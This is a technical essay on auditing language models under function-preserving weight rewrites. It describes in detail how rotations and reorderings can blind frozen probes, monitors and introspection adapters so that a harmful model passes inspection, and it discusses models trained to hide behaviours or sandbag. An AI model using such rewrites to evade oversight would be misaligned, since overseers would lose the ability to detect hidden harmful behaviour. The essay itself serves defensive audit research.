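An inspector who has a trusted earlier copy of a model can look for tampering by subtracting one set of weights from the other. Consider two inputs, two ReLU neurons and two outputs. The columns of W_in hold each neuron's incoming weights and the rows of W_out hold its outgoing weights:

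W_in = [1 5; 4 2], W_out = [2 0; 0 3]

The semicolon separates rows. Swapping the two neurons gives

W_in′ = [5 1; 2 4], W_out′ = [0 3; 2 0]

For the input (0, 1), the neurons in the first version have activations (4, 2) and the outputs are (8, 6). In the second version the activations are (2, 4), but the outputs are still (8, 6), because the two versions give the same outputs for every input. However, W_in − W_in′ is [−4 4; 2 −2]. The square root of the sum of its squared entries is 6.3, compared with 6.8 for W_in itself, so by this measure the second version looks almost completely rewritten.

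Suppose someone tampers with the original by changing the 4 in W_in to a 3. That weight differs by only 1, but the outputs for the same input become (6, 6). Ranking the two modified versions by how much their weights differ from the original would put the harmless copy first.

The problem is just as bad in a large model. If someone applies a random rotation R to the residual stream, a matrix W that reads from the stream becomes RᵀW, and

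‖W − RᵀW‖² = 2‖W‖² − 2⟨W, RᵀW⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. For a random rotation in thousands of dimensions the last term is usually close to zero, so the difference is about 1.41 times as large as W. Two unrelated matrices of that size would typically be equally far apart. With changes of scale there is no upper limit at all, because multiplying W_V by c and dividing W_O by c makes the difference in W_V equal to (c − 1)W_V.

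A small difference in the weights can also be cause for concern. In another of Kundu's experiments, Claude changed 6,144 of the 752 million weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open language model, and the model's score on a set of math problems rose from 6.7 to 58.1 percent. The edit worked largely by stopping the model from repeating itself until it ran out of tokens. If changing 0.0008 percent of the weights can have that much effect, a harmful edit could be equally small.

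Subtracting one model's weights from the other's remains useful when both models use the same coordinates, as a fine-tuned model and its starting point usually do. A difference of exactly zero proves that two models with the same program compute the same function. But a large difference in every layer could mean retraining, a function-preserving rewrite or both. Comparing products of paired matrices, such as W_V W_O, removes the effect of basis changes inside attention heads, and converting both models to a canonical form could remove more. All of these comparisons assume that the reference model is sound.

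In one of Kundu's experiments, products of weight matrices worked where raw differences between weights didn't help. He fine-tuned three pairs of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, so that one model in each pair tried to answer correctly and the other agreed with whatever answer the user suggested. Claude had to find the agreeable model from the weights. It noted that it couldn't identify the model from the size of the difference, so it multiplied each head's W_V W_O by the embedding and unembedding to see how strongly the head copied answer labels such as "A" or "3". It chose correctly in all six attempts.

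That product does not depend on the coordinates once the norms' gains are folded into the weights. But the sample was only three pairs, and guessing would get all three right one time in eight. The fine-tuning also made the difference unusually easy to see, because agreeing with the user often meant copying a label.

### Readers built to respect the symmetries

A developer can also build a reader that cannot respond to certain changes, instead of preparing the weights first. Wolanowsky and colleagues did this for complete language models using graph metanetworks. A metanetwork is a neural network that takes another network's weights as input, and a graph metanetwork represents those weights as a graph. Each neuron or stream coordinate is a node, and each weight is on an edge between two nodes. The metanetwork repeatedly updates every node by adding up messages from its neighbors. The sum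 is the same in any order, so renumbering the nodes does not change the result.

A simple graph of this kind would allow reorderings that change what the model computes. For instance, each coordinate of the residual stream appears in every layer, so an order chosen in one layer must apply in all of them. Wolanowsky and colleagues add unweighted edges to connect the nodes for the same coordinate, and a node for each attention head to connect that head's parts.

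The metanetwork has two versions. One places the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O on the graph's edges, so any invertible basis change inside a head cancels before the metanetwork processes the weights. The other keeps the four matrices separate and is unaffected only by reordering a head's dimensions. The first handles more function-preserving changes but takes more computing resources. With a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions and heads of 128, the product W_Q W_Kᵀ has 16.8 million entries, 16 times as many as W_Q and W_K have together.

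For the version with products, they prove that two sets of weights give the same graph exactly when changes on their list turn one into the other, provided that each head's matrices have no redundant columns. The list contains basis changes inside heads and reorderings of heads, neurons, stream coordinates and vocabulary. Equivalent weights therefore give the same graph and the same prediction, and the graph loses only the differences that these changes make. The metanetwork may still be unable to use all the information in the graph, and it may treat some different graphs as identical.

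An important gap in the guarantee is that it covers reordering of the residual stream but not rotation. Rotating a model, for example with a method such as QuaRot, gives a different graph, and the theorem does not limit how much the prediction can change. Wolanowsky and colleagues suggest first using a canonical form to remove the changes of scale that their list omits. With rotary encoding, W_Q W_Kᵀ describes a head's scores only at distance zero, so a real difference between models could be missing from the graph.

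Wolanowsky and colleagues tested the metanetworks on three tasks that resemble parts of an audit. In the first, the metanetworks had to estimate the proportions of Shakespeare, children's stories and Wikipedia in the training data of language models with 90,000 to 150,000 parameters, each trained on its own mixture. For the other two tasks, the researchers trained 4,000 models with 3 to 5 million parameters on Shakespeare and fine-tuned half of them on Wikipedia. The metanetworks had to identify the fine-tuned models, and then which of their weights had changed, without seeing the earlier versions.

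| Reader | Average error in training mixture (percentage points) | Fine-tuned or not (% correct) | Which weights changed (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network on the full weight list | 19.5 | 50.0 | 75.9 |
| Earlier graph metanetwork | 14.4 | 83.7 | 90.4 |
| New version, separate matrices | 12.1 | 84.8 | 95.2 |
| New version, matrix products | 11.9 | 86.1 | – |

The plain network did no better than chance at detecting fine-tuning, as half the models were fine-tuned and it was right half the time. Most of the improvement came from using a graph at all. Accounting for every basis change inside a head, rather than only reordering, added 1.3 points on one task and almost nothing on the other. This small gain is understandable because the main experiments measured accuracy on models as training left them, and ordinary training does not deliberately apply large basis changes. For the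 changes on the list, the theorem guarantees the same result on rewritten copies, apart from rounding. An inspector would need to know how far accuracy would fall on a rotated copy, which is still an open question.

### From image networks to safety audits

The algebra applies in full to language models, and transformers allow more kinds of rewrite than the image networks do. The percentages differed widely even between two configurations of HiddenProbe, so they don't apply to language models. Neither Cha and colleagues nor Wolanowsky and colleagues tested a tool that reads weights to look for dangerous behavior in a full-size language model.

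Output readers worked best for images, but their success carries over least to language models. Outputs at 81 positions capture most of what a small image network does. No comparable list of prompts exists for a language model. Inspectors also turn to the weights because some behavior may never appear in the outputs they sample. If a model misbehaves only after a particular phrase, for example, an output reader will miss it unless someone happens to try that phrase.

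Some audit questions also concern a model's history more than its function, such as what data it was trained on or whether someone has fine-tuned it. For these, a reader can reasonably use incidental traces of training as evidence. Claude recognized some of Kundu's untrained networks because their weights stayed within the range that a common software library uses for starting values. This inference is sound for an unaltered file, but in a ReLU network, rescaling the neurons could remove the evidence by pushing the weights outside that range without changing any output. A developer of such a reader can measure this risk with little work by rewriting the models in the test set, keeping their outputs the same, and running the reader again.

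## Can a developer or attacker use these changes to pass an inspection?

A function-preserving change can help a harmful model pass an inspection, but only if several things go wrong together. The argument has five premises:

1. The inspector calibrated the tool on other weights.
2. The tool's result depends on the coordinates that the change affects.
3. The adversary can alter the weights after the calibration and before the inspection.
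4. The inspector neither refits the tool on the inspected model nor converts the model to a standard form.
5. The broken tool reads "safe" and not "faulty".

The adversary may be the model's developer or anyone else who wants the model to pass the inspection. If all five premises hold, the tool fails to detect what it would otherwise have detected, and the model's outputs don't reveal the change. The argument fails for a particular tool and inspection if any premise is false.

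### Tools that come from other models

The first premise applies to any tool that someone builds once and then uses on many models. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built one that makes fine-tuned language models describe the behaviors they learned in training. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each with a known behavior, such as adding errors when a user asks for spelling corrections. They then trained a single LoRA adapter on the copies jointly, so that each copy would describe its own behavior when asked.

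This introspection adapter also works on models outside that set. One test used the 56 models of AuditBench, an earlier benchmark. Each model has a hidden behavior, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests, and was trained not to disclose it when questioned. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 described their behavior correctly at least once.

The premise is false if the inspector calibrates the tool on the same weights being inspected. A rotation made before calibration does no harm, because the inspector then fits the tool to the rotated coordinates from the start.

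The second premise holds for frozen probes, many weight readers and introspection adapters, which all consist of numbers fitted to one set of coordinates. It is false for tests of a model's outputs and for findings about attention patterns or the removal of whole heads. It is also false if the adversary chooses the wrong change, such as rotating the residual stream when the monitor reads neuron activations.

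An inspector can sometimes rule out the third premise with a cryptographic hash, a short code that software computes from a file's contents. Changing even one weight almost certainly changes the hash, so if the hash at inspection matches the hash at calibration, nobody has rewritten the weights in between. This works for a company that monitors one fixed model, but it doesn't help with a tool like the introspection adapter, because every fine-tuned model is a new file with a new hash, whether or not someone has also changed its coordinates.

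### When can the inspector refit?

Whether the fourth premise holds depends largely on where the tool's labels come from. For a probe that detects harmful requests, the labels describe the prompts, so the inspector can run the same prompts through the inspected model and train a new probe. A probe for lying is harder to refit because the labels depend on what the model does. The inspector first has to collect known lies from the inspected model, for example by instructing it to answer falsely, and these may differ from the lies it tells unprompted.

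Introspection adapters are harder still, because each labeled example is a whole fine-tuned model. Shenoy and colleagues ran an experiment for another purpose that gives a rough idea of the work involved. They took a model with a hidden behavior, fine-tuned copies of it with other, known behaviors, and trained a new adapter on those copies, without ever training it to report the hidden behavior.

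They did this for two models. With the new adapters, the models reported their hidden behaviors in 8 and 10 percent of responses. Without an adapter, neither model ever reported its behavior. When the adapter's training started from a model without the hidden behavior, as is usual, the rates were 22 and 26 percent.

An adapter trained this way fits the inspected model's coordinates, so an earlier rewrite wouldn't disable it. But the inspector would have to fine-tune many copies of every model, and the signal would be less than half as strong. An inspector with many models to check would be tempted to keep using the old adapter, which makes the fourth premise realistic for this tool.

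### Does a broken tool read "safe"?

The fifth premise is easy to overlook, but an inspector can test it directly. A random change of coordinates replaces the tool's signal with noise rather than turning "harmful" into "safe", and the effect of that noise depends on the tool's design.

A monitor that raises an alarm only above a threshold will often raise none when it reads noise, so the model appears safe. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions, the share of harmful prompts that the frozen monitor caught fell from 84 to about 0.17 percent. But a rotation can also make a monitor flag every prompt, and an inspector would not take that as a sign that the model is safe.

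Other tools fail in the opposite direction, by overstating how much the model has changed. If an inspector expects only small differences from a reference checkpoint, a rotated copy will look almost completely rewritten, which draws attention to a model that might otherwise have passed.

If an introspection adapter fails, the model could easily appear safe. Shenoy and colleagues tested a model with 52 implanted behaviors that exploit biases in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training. Across 100 questions, the model's answers disclosed 16 of these behaviors with the adapter and only 2 without it. If a change of coordinates disabled the adapter, the inspector would probably see about as few disclosures as without it, and could conclude that the model had little to report.

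### Positive controls on the inspected model

To tell whether the model is safe or the tool is broken, the inspector needs a positive control, which is a case where the inspector already knows the tool should raise the alarm. The inspector needs to run this control on the inspected model. Running it on the reference model would not help, because the tool still works there.

For the monitor above, a few plainly harmful prompts are enough for a positive control. If the intact monitor catches 84 percent of such prompts, and the results are independent, it misses five in a row about once in 10,000 tries. The broken monitor misses all five about 99 percent of the time. The inspector should also include some harmless prompts, because otherwise a monitor that flags everything would pass.

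A control for an introspection adapter takes more work. The inspector can fine-tune a copy of the inspected model to have a known, harmless behavior, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context, which is one of the behaviors Shenoy and colleagues used for training. The inspector then attaches the adapter and asks the copy about unusual behavior. If the copy keeps mentioning tidal pools but never reports doing so, the adapter's failure to reveal anything worse in the inspected model is not evidence of safety.

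The inspector has to train the known behavior into the inspected weights. Like the introspection adapter, a saved behavior adapter from another model fits the old coordinates, so attaching it could fail too.

The number of questions matters because even an intact adapter often misses a behavior. In one test by Shenoy and colleagues, models reported their hidden behavior in 7 to 28 percent of answers. At 7 percent, 30 independent answers from an intact adapter would include no correct report about 11 percent of the time. With 100 answers, this would happen less than 0.1 percent of the time.

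The control should also be about as hard to detect as the behavior that worries the inspector. Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately underperform on tests. The adapter produced reports of sandbagging in 33.0 percent of responses, compared with 15.8 percent for similar models that do not sandbag. A partly damaged adapter might no longer show this difference but still detect an obvious habit, such as talking about tidal pools.

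These controls work best against random changes. An adversary who knows the tool and the control cases could look for a change that leaves those cases detectable but hides the rest. It is unclear how often such a change exists or how hard it would be to find. The inspector can make the search harder by keeping the control cases secret and choosing them only after receiving the weights.

A failed control shows that the tool doesn't work on this model, but not why. Ordinary fine-tuning or compression with a rotation method could also cause the failure, so the inspector should investigate before accusing anyone of cheating.

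### Who can change the weights?

Whether the third premise holds depends on the threat model, which describes what the adversary can change, when, and with what knowledge. The trust boundary separates the parts of the process the inspector relies on from those the adversary may control. The table compares three common situations.

| Situation | What the adversary controls | Can the adversary rewrite the weights after calibration? |
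|---|---|---|
| A customer orders fine-tuning from a provider | Training data | No, as long as the provider runs the training |
| A third party publishes a fine-tuned model | The whole weight file | Yes, before publishing it |
| A developer undergoes an inspection | The weights, and often the inspector's access to them | Yes, unless the inspector has already recorded a hash |

Many providers run fine-tuning themselves on training examples that customers send. A malicious **customer who supplies only data** can try to teach the model harmful behavior but has no direct way to rotate its weights. Fine-tuning moves the coordinates somewhat, but the probes Tsatsos tested still worked afterward.

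Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter against an attack of this kind. They trained nine models to answer harmful requests when both request and answer were in a cipher, but to behave normally in plain text. The training data were either harmless or encrypted, so a provider who read them might not notice the attack.

Each model answered a fixed set of questions with the adapter attached, and its answers were condensed into five guesses about the hidden behavior. A guess was correct at least once for seven of the nine models, and in 57.8 percent of all runs. The adapter therefore misses some attacks even when nobody has deliberately changed the coordinates. It revealed that the models no longer refused harmful requests, but not that they used a cipher.

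A company might download a fine-tuned model published by a supplier it doesn't trust and check it with a tool calibrated on the public base model. The supplier controls the weights until publication, so the third premise holds. *Symmetry Defeats Auditing* (Merrill and Medley, 2026) reports that function-preserving changes made an introspection adapter much worse at detecting implanted behaviors in seven fine-tuned models.

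This result does not contradict those of Shenoy and colleagues, because a tool can be useful when the provider controls the weights and still be unreliable when an adversary does. Shenoy's team considered a provider that runs the fine-tuning and then checks the result, so the customer never touches the weights. Merrill and Medley assume that the adversary delivers the finished weights to the inspector.

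The second situation still matters for this tool, even if its developers built it for the first. They published their adapters for anyone to download, and a company that downloads them may want to check models from strangers. Merrill and Medley reasonably object that papers on auditing tools often leave out who controls the model and when. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the third premise applies.

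A developer under inspection has full control of the weights and may know which tools the inspector will use. But the first premise, that the inspector relies on a probe calibrated on an earlier version, is often false here. An outside inspector seeing a new, unpublished model for the first time may have no earlier version to calibrate a probe on, and would then have to fit it to the model at hand. The risk is greater when the inspector returns, because the inspector now has a probe from the first visit and the developer may have released an update in different coordinates.

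A dishonest developer also has simpler options, such as showing the inspector a different model from the one customers use. A function-preserving rewrite is harder to detect. The inspected model behaves exactly like the deployed one, so comparing their outputs reveals no difference, and the developer can explain the new coordinates as routine compression. Comparing the hashes of the inspected and deployed files can expose a substituted model, but not a rewrite that the developer applied to both.

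The inspector's access determines which defenses are possible. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, model architecture remains off limits. An evaluator who doesn't know the architecture can't easily work out which weight changes preserve the model's function exactly or convert the model to a standard form. But a simple positive control for a probe only requires the evaluator to run known cases through the model and see the probe's scores.

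### Why the reference needs authentication

An adversary who chooses the reference checkpoint can defeat a comparison with it without making any function-preserving changes. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) describes this problem for an audit that looks for models that have had their ability to refuse harmful requests removed. The audit compares each model with a base model. If uploaders can choose the base model, they can name the uploaded model itself, and every difference will be zero.

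A less obvious trick is to name as the reference a related model that has already lost its refusals. Both models that Hurtado tested this way passed the audit. Hurtado concludes that the audit is only as strong as the proof of where the reference came from, and recommends rejecting references that uploaders supply.

Instead, the original publisher can sign the base model's hash with a private key. Anyone can then use the publisher's public key to check that the hash is genuine and compare it with their file's hash. Hurtado also suggests using secure hardware to certify records of a model's training.

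The same problem affects tools that an inspector calibrates on the reference. If an adversary supplies a reference and a fine-tuned model in different coordinates, the inspector's probe will seem reliable because it works on the reference, but it will fail on the fine-tuned model. Authenticating the reference prevents the adversary from choosing the reference's coordinates, but not from rewriting the fine-tuned model, so the inspector also needs a positive control.

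A signature proves who published a file, but it doesn't prove that the model in it is harmless. Signature checks also reject harmless changes. If someone rotates the authentic base model's weights, the file's hash no longer matches, even though the model computes the same function.

### An honest reason to release changed coordinates

A publisher may also change a model's coordinates to protect it from misuse. Anyone who downloads open weights can edit them, for example to weaken the model's safety training. In *Secret Coordinates*, Choi proposes that publishers use a secret key to choose a function-preserving change and apply it before release. People without the key then have to edit the model in unfamiliar coordinates. Someone with the key can undo the change, make an edit, and apply the change again.

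Choi's main theorem concerns a linear model with two matrices, f(x) = xAB, where the vector xA holds d hidden features. Some editing methods scale each feature separately, which changes the model to xA(I + D)B. D is a diagonal matrix, so the edit has only d parameters.

Now suppose the publisher releases AR and RᵀB in place of A and B, where R is a random orthogonal matrix. In the new coordinates, the same edit is

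xAR(I + RᵀDR)RᵀB = xA(I + D)B

The editor therefore needs the matrix RᵀDR, which is generally not diagonal. For example, if there are two features and D has 1 and −1 on its diagonal, the edit doubles the first feature and deletes the second. If R is an eighth of a turn, then

RᵀDR = [0 1; 1 0]

Nothing is left on the diagonal, so someone who can make only diagonal edits cannot reproduce any part of this one.

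The theorem shows that if the diagonal entries of D add up to zero (D is "trace-free"), a random R leaves on average 2/(d + 2) of the edit's energy, the sum of its squared entries, on the diagonal of RᵀDR. This fraction is one half with two features and about 0.05 percent with 4,096.

To see why, let s₁, …, s_d be the diagonal entries of D. Each diagonal entry of RᵀDR has the form Σ s_a r_a², where r is a random vector of length 1. For such a vector, the average of r_a⁴ is 3/(d(d + 2)), and the average of r_a²r_b² for two different coordinates is 1/(d(d + 2)). Squaring the sum and averaging gives

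(3 Σ s_a² + Σ s_a s_b) / (d(d + 2))

where the second sum covers all pairs with a ≠ b. Because the entries of D add up to zero, that second sum equals −Σ s_a². The result is 2 Σ s_a² / (d(d + 2)) for each diagonal entry, and adding up all d entries gives the fraction 2/(d + 2).

The trace-free condition excludes edits that strengthen all features equally. Such an edit has D = μI for some number μ, and it looks the same in every basis because Rᵀ(μI)R = μI. Any other diagonal edit is the sum of a uniform change, which stays visible, and a trace-free part, which the rotation mostly hides.

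The protection is limited because the rotation does not change the edit's rank. Switching off a single feature takes one number in the original coordinates and a full matrix in the released ones, but that matrix still has rank one. A rank-one LoRA adapter can therefore express it with 2d numbers, or 8,192 when d is 4,096, which is very few by the standards of language models. Choi says the method breaks "locality, not rank" and acknowledges that it doesn't stop full fine-tuning or sufficiently large LoRA adapters. An attacker might also recover the original coordinates by aligning the model with a related public model.

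In a transformer, some easy edits would stay easy after a function-preserving change. Such a change can reorder the neurons in an MLP but not mix them, so an edit that strengthens or weakens individual neurons stays diagonal, and the attacker only has to find the right neurons again. Function-preserving changes can also rotate the residual stream and the values of attention heads, but the theorem doesn't show how much harder these rotations would make it to edit a trained language model.

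Secret coordinates would obstruct outside inspectors as well as unauthorized editors, because tools calibrated on another version would no longer work on the released weights. The publisher could solve this by giving inspectors the key, so that they can convert their tools to the released coordinates. Inspectors could also verify the key by undoing the change and comparing the result with an authenticated copy of the original weights. But each additional person with the key makes a leak more likely, and a leak would remove the protection.

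## How can an inspector get results that do not depend on coordinates?

An inspector who holds a publisher's secret key can convert existing tools to the released coordinates. Without a key, the inspector can refit the tools, measure something that the coordinates do not affect, or move the model into coordinates that the tools already fit. Making sure that nobody changes the weights after calibration also helps.

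### Refitting the tool

The simplest remedy for a probe is to retrain it on the inspected model. This can work because an exact transformation does not remove information from the activations. If every activation x becomes y = xA, where A is invertible, then any rule g that predicts a property from x has a counterpart, g(yA⁻¹), that gives the same predictions from y.

Li, Wang and Liew (2023) make a similar point about neuron activations in *Linear Functionality Equivalence Attack against Deep Neural Network Watermarks*. Let Y be a matrix of activations with one row per neuron and one column per input. Reordering and rescaling the neurons turns Y into φY, where φ is an invertible matrix, so both matrices have the same row space (the set of all weighted sums of their rows). Apart from its bias, a linear probe's scores on these inputs are one such weighted sum. Linear probes on the rewritten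 model can therefore produce exactly the same lists of scores as linear probes on the original.

This guarantees that a good probe exists, but not that training will find it. After a rotation, training with an L2 penalty leads to an equivalent probe, while training with an L1 penalty may not.

The inspector needs examples with and without the property, plus a separate set for testing. Setting a threshold for a low false-alarm rate requires many harmless examples. If a monitor may flag only one harmless prompt in 1,000, its threshold must be the 99.9th percentile of harmless scores. With 1,000 harmless prompts, that threshold depends on the one or two highest scores. With 10,000, about ten scores lie above it, and that number still varies by roughly a third due to chance.

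As the previous section explained, these examples are harder to get when the labels describe the model's own behavior.

### Measuring quantities that stay the same

An inspector without labels can measure an invariant instead. Take a head's combined value-output matrix G = W_V W_O, after folding the norms' gains into the weights. As shown earlier, basis changes inside the head leave G alone, and a rotation R of the residual stream turns it into RᵀGR without changing its singular values. To see why, let UΣVᵀ be the singular value decomposition of G, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ holds the singular values. Then

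RᵀGR = (RᵀU) Σ (RᵀV)ᵀ

RᵀU and RᵀV are still orthogonal, so (RᵀU)Σ(RᵀV)ᵀ is a singular value decomposition of the new matrix, and the singular values in Σ are unchanged. The eigenvalues of G also stay the same. Bento proposes combining several such numbers into a signature for each head.

The table assumes folded gains and covers the transformations described earlier. "Overall scale" means multiplying everything that writes to the residual stream by one constant.

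| Quantity | Survives | Changes under |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values of W_V | Rotation of the stream | Basis changes between values and outputs |
| Entries of W_V W_O | Basis changes inside the head | Rotation of the stream, overall scale |
| Singular values of W_V W_O | Basis changes inside the head, rotation of the stream | Overall scale, which multiplies them all by the same factor |
| Singular values of W_Q Θ(Δ) W_Kᵀ at a fixed distance Δ | Basis changes inside the head, rotation of the stream, overall scale | Scaling of W_Q in models with query-key normalization |
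| Singular values of W_up in SwiGLU | Reordering of neurons, rotation of the stream | Rescaling of neurons |
| Singular values of W_gate in SwiGLU | Reordering and rescaling of neurons, rotation of the stream | None of the listed changes |
| Dot products between tokens' stream vectors | Rotation of the stream, changes inside heads and MLPs | Overall scale |

François and Ravera recommend the dot products in the last row as a replacement for the vectors themselves.

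Most of the evidence from language models comes from fingerprinting, which tries to determine whether one model derives from another. *SELF* (2025) builds a fingerprint from singular values and eigenvalues. Reordering a model's weights moved this fingerprint by 0.0049, and random basis changes inside the attention heads of OPT-1.3B, a small open model, moved it by at most 0.0259. Rounding probably explains these small shifts.

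*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares several fingerprints on reordered copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A method that compares weights position by position performed clearly worse after reordering, especially of the residual coordinates. Methods that use invariant combinations of weights, or a similarity score for activations that rotation does not change, stayed stable. The test covered only reordering, so support for their stability under general rotations comes from the algebra.

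Different functions can have the same invariants. Suppose W_V W_O is the 2×2 identity matrix in one head and a quarter turn in another. Both matrices have singular values 1 and 1, but the first head copies a vector and the second writes something perpendicular to it. Their eigenvalues differ (1 and 1 for the identity, i and −i for the quarter turn). Singular values of separate heads also don't show how the heads relate to each other, for example whether one head writes in the direction that another reads.

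Such confusions occur in practice. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) tests a gate-matrix fingerprint on 120 pairs of models. At a similarity threshold of 0.9, the fingerprint matched 27 of the 30 related pairs but also 4 of the 90 unrelated ones.

An invariant also has to predict something the inspector cares about, which is a larger limitation for safety audits. Bento's ρ helps find induction heads, but no comparable invariant for deception or hidden behavior appears in this literature.

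### Computing a canonical form

A canonical form keeps all the information about the function and removes only the arbitrary choices. The earlier two-neuron network shows how it works:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(3x − 1) + ReLU(x + 2)

First, we normalize each neuron by the length of its incoming weight and bias, as in the tests on image networks. Then we sort the neurons by outgoing weight, largest first.

| Version | Neuron | Incoming weight and bias | Length | Normalized | New outgoing weight |
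|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | 3, −1 | 3.16 | 0.95, −0.32 | 2 × 3.16 = 6.32 |
| Original | B | 1, 2 | 2.24 | 0.45, 0.89 | 1 × 2.24 = 2.24 |
| Swapped and rescaled | B | 1, 2 | 2.24 | 0.45, 0.89 | 1 × 2.24 = 2.24 |
| Swapped and rescaled | A | 12, −4 | 12.65 | 0.95, −0.32 | 0.5 × 12.65 = 6.32 |

Both versions end up with A first and the same numbers throughout, so any tool that reads the canonical form gives the same result for both.

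If two different neurons have the same outgoing weight, the sort needs a second criterion, such as the incoming weight. *Interfaces and Modules* points out that if two neurons have identical incoming weights and biases, their outgoing weights can change without changing the function, as long as the sum stays the same. For example, 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(x) equals 1·ReLU(x) + 4·ReLU(x). We can merge such neurons into one, here 5·ReLU(x), and delete neurons that always output zero.

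Near-ties are a more serious problem. If two neurons have outgoing weights of 1.000 and 1.001, a little fine-tuning can reverse their order, which swaps two whole rows of the canonical form while hardly changing the function. De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2024), in *Find the Lady*, examined this in an image classifier. In one layer, the smallest gap between the sizes of two neurons' weights was about 0.00001. When they stored the weights with fewer bits, ranking by size failed to recover the original order well before the classifier lost accuracy.

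A better sorting rule can't remove these jumps in general. Suppose two neurons have incoming weights (cos t, sin t) and (−cos t, −sin t) and are otherwise identical. As t goes from 0 to 180 degrees, their weights gradually trade places. A rule without jumps would keep the same neuron first throughout, so it would list the weights in the opposite order at the end. But the final network is the starting network with its neurons swapped, so a canonical form must list the weights in the same order for both. Every rule must therefore jump somewhere along the way.

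Paired matrices, such as those for values and outputs, need a separate rule. We can decompose the product W_V W_O into UΣVᵀ, keep only the non-zero singular values, and set W_V = UΣ^½ and W_O = Σ^½Vᵀ. This balances the two matrices, like the rescaling that Kim used for gradient scores. It also fixes their basis except for the sign of each column of U, which we can choose, for example, by making the column's largest entry positive.

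When two singular values are equal, this method does not determine unique singular directions. When they are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can rotate those directions a lot. For a small positive ε, the matrices [1+ε 0; 0 1−ε] and [1 ε; ε 1] are almost the same and have the same singular values, but the singular directions of the first lie along the axes, while those of the second lie at 45 degrees to them.

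*Weight-Space Physics* (2026), which studies networks for quantum field theory, uses another rule. It multiplies one matrix by whatever matrix turns its first square block into the identity, and adjusts the other matrix of the pair to match. The result is unique because any further change would alter the identity block. The rule works only if the first block is invertible. According to the paper, full rank is enough, but [0 1] has full rank and no multiple of it starts with 1. When the block is nearly non-invertible, a small change in the weights can greatly change the result. For example, [0.001 1] becomes [1 1000], while [−0.001 1] becomes [1 −1000].

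For rotations of the residual stream, an inspector can use the embedding matrix E. Let the columns of B be the eigenvectors of EᵀE, in order of their eigenvalues. The canonical embedding is EB, and all other matrices rotate to match. If someone has already rotated the model by R, the eigenvectors become RᵀB, and the result is the same:

ER · RᵀB = EB

The inspector again needs rules for signs and ties, and rotary models also need a rule for each plane of the queries and keys. The procedure needs no labels or reference model, but the inspector must know the architecture in detail. A reader can still be inaccurate when its input is invariant, as the tests on image networks showed.

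### Matching neurons to a trusted reference

An inspector with a reference checkpoint can convert the inspected model to the reference's coordinates. Tools calibrated on the reference then work again, and subtracting one model's weights from the other's becomes meaningful.

Methods for recovering the order of neurons come largely from watermarking, in which a developer hides a signature in a network's weights to prove ownership. Reordering the neurons makes many such signatures unreadable. De Sousa Trias and colleagues restore the order by matching each reference neuron to the neuron in the altered network whose incoming weights are most similar, measured by cosine similarity.

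They tested this on one layer each of nine image and video models. After the models were trained further, for up to 10 percent of the original number of epochs, the method put every neuron back in place. In most models, it also matched nearly all the neurons after damage that ruined the model's performance. For example, one classifier was wrong on 99.9 percent of images after its weights were rounded to 4 bits, but its neurons could still be identified. The main exception was the object detector YOLOv5. The method put only 76 percent of its neurons back in place after they added random noise as large as the typical spread of the weights.

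Cosine similarity ignores size, so De Sousa Trias and colleagues add a check on the length of each neuron's weights. In a ReLU network, this check would also flag harmless rescaling, so it is better to normalize both networks first and then compare outgoing weights as well.

Choosing the best match for each neuron separately can assign two reference neurons to the same candidate. Suppose the similarities are as follows.

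| | Candidate a | Candidate b |
|---|---|---|
| Reference neuron 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Reference neuron 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Both reference neurons are most similar to a. Matching 1 with a and 2 with b gives a total similarity of 1.00, while matching 1 with b and 2 with a gives 1.65, so the second matching is better. Finding the one-to-one matching with the highest total is called the assignment problem. The Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly in roughly n³ steps for n neurons. An MLP of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 neurons, so this takes about 1.3 trillion steps, which is feasible. Trying all 11,008! orders would be infeasible. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) uses this algorithm to align networks from different training runs, comparing each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together.

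Li and colleagues match activations instead of weights. Their method, NeuronMap, stores the activations Y of the original network on a fixed set of inputs and runs the same inputs through the suspect network to get Y′ = φY. If Y is invertible, then φ = Y′Y⁻¹.

For the two-neuron network, the inputs x = 1 and x = 0 are enough. Neuron A has activations 2 and 0, and neuron B has 3 and 2. In the swapped and rescaled version, the first row belongs to B and the second to A:

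Y = [2 0; 3 2], Y′ = [3 2; 8 0], Y′Y⁻¹ = [0 1; 4 0]

The result shows both the swap and the factor of 4. The inputs need no labels, and when there are more inputs than neurons, least squares gives an estimate of φ. If someone has also fine-tuned the network, the estimate will not be an exact reordering and rescaling, so NeuronMap matches neurons one at a time to give it that form.

Li and colleagues tested five watermarking methods on six networks, the largest being the language model RoBERTa-large. After they reordered and rescaled the neurons in the two layers that held the watermark, the AUC for telling watermarked networks from independent ones was at most 0.59. With NeuronMap, the AUC was 1.00 in every case.

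They also write that the weights alone are not enough to undo such a change, because both sides of a weight matrix may have changed. But the weights are enough if the inspector also has the reference weights. The first layer takes the network's input, whose coordinates are fixed, so De Sousa Trias and colleagues match that layer's neurons to the reference first, undo the change there, and move on to the next layer.

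### Recovering a rotation

A rotation of the residual stream mixes coordinates, so matching them one by one does not work. But the embedding matrix shows the rotation directly. If E is the reference embedding and E′ the inspected one, we look for the orthogonal matrix R that makes ‖E′ − ER‖² as small as possible. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has a closed-form solution. Expanding the square gives

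‖E′‖² + ‖E‖² − 2·Tr(RᵀEᵀE′)

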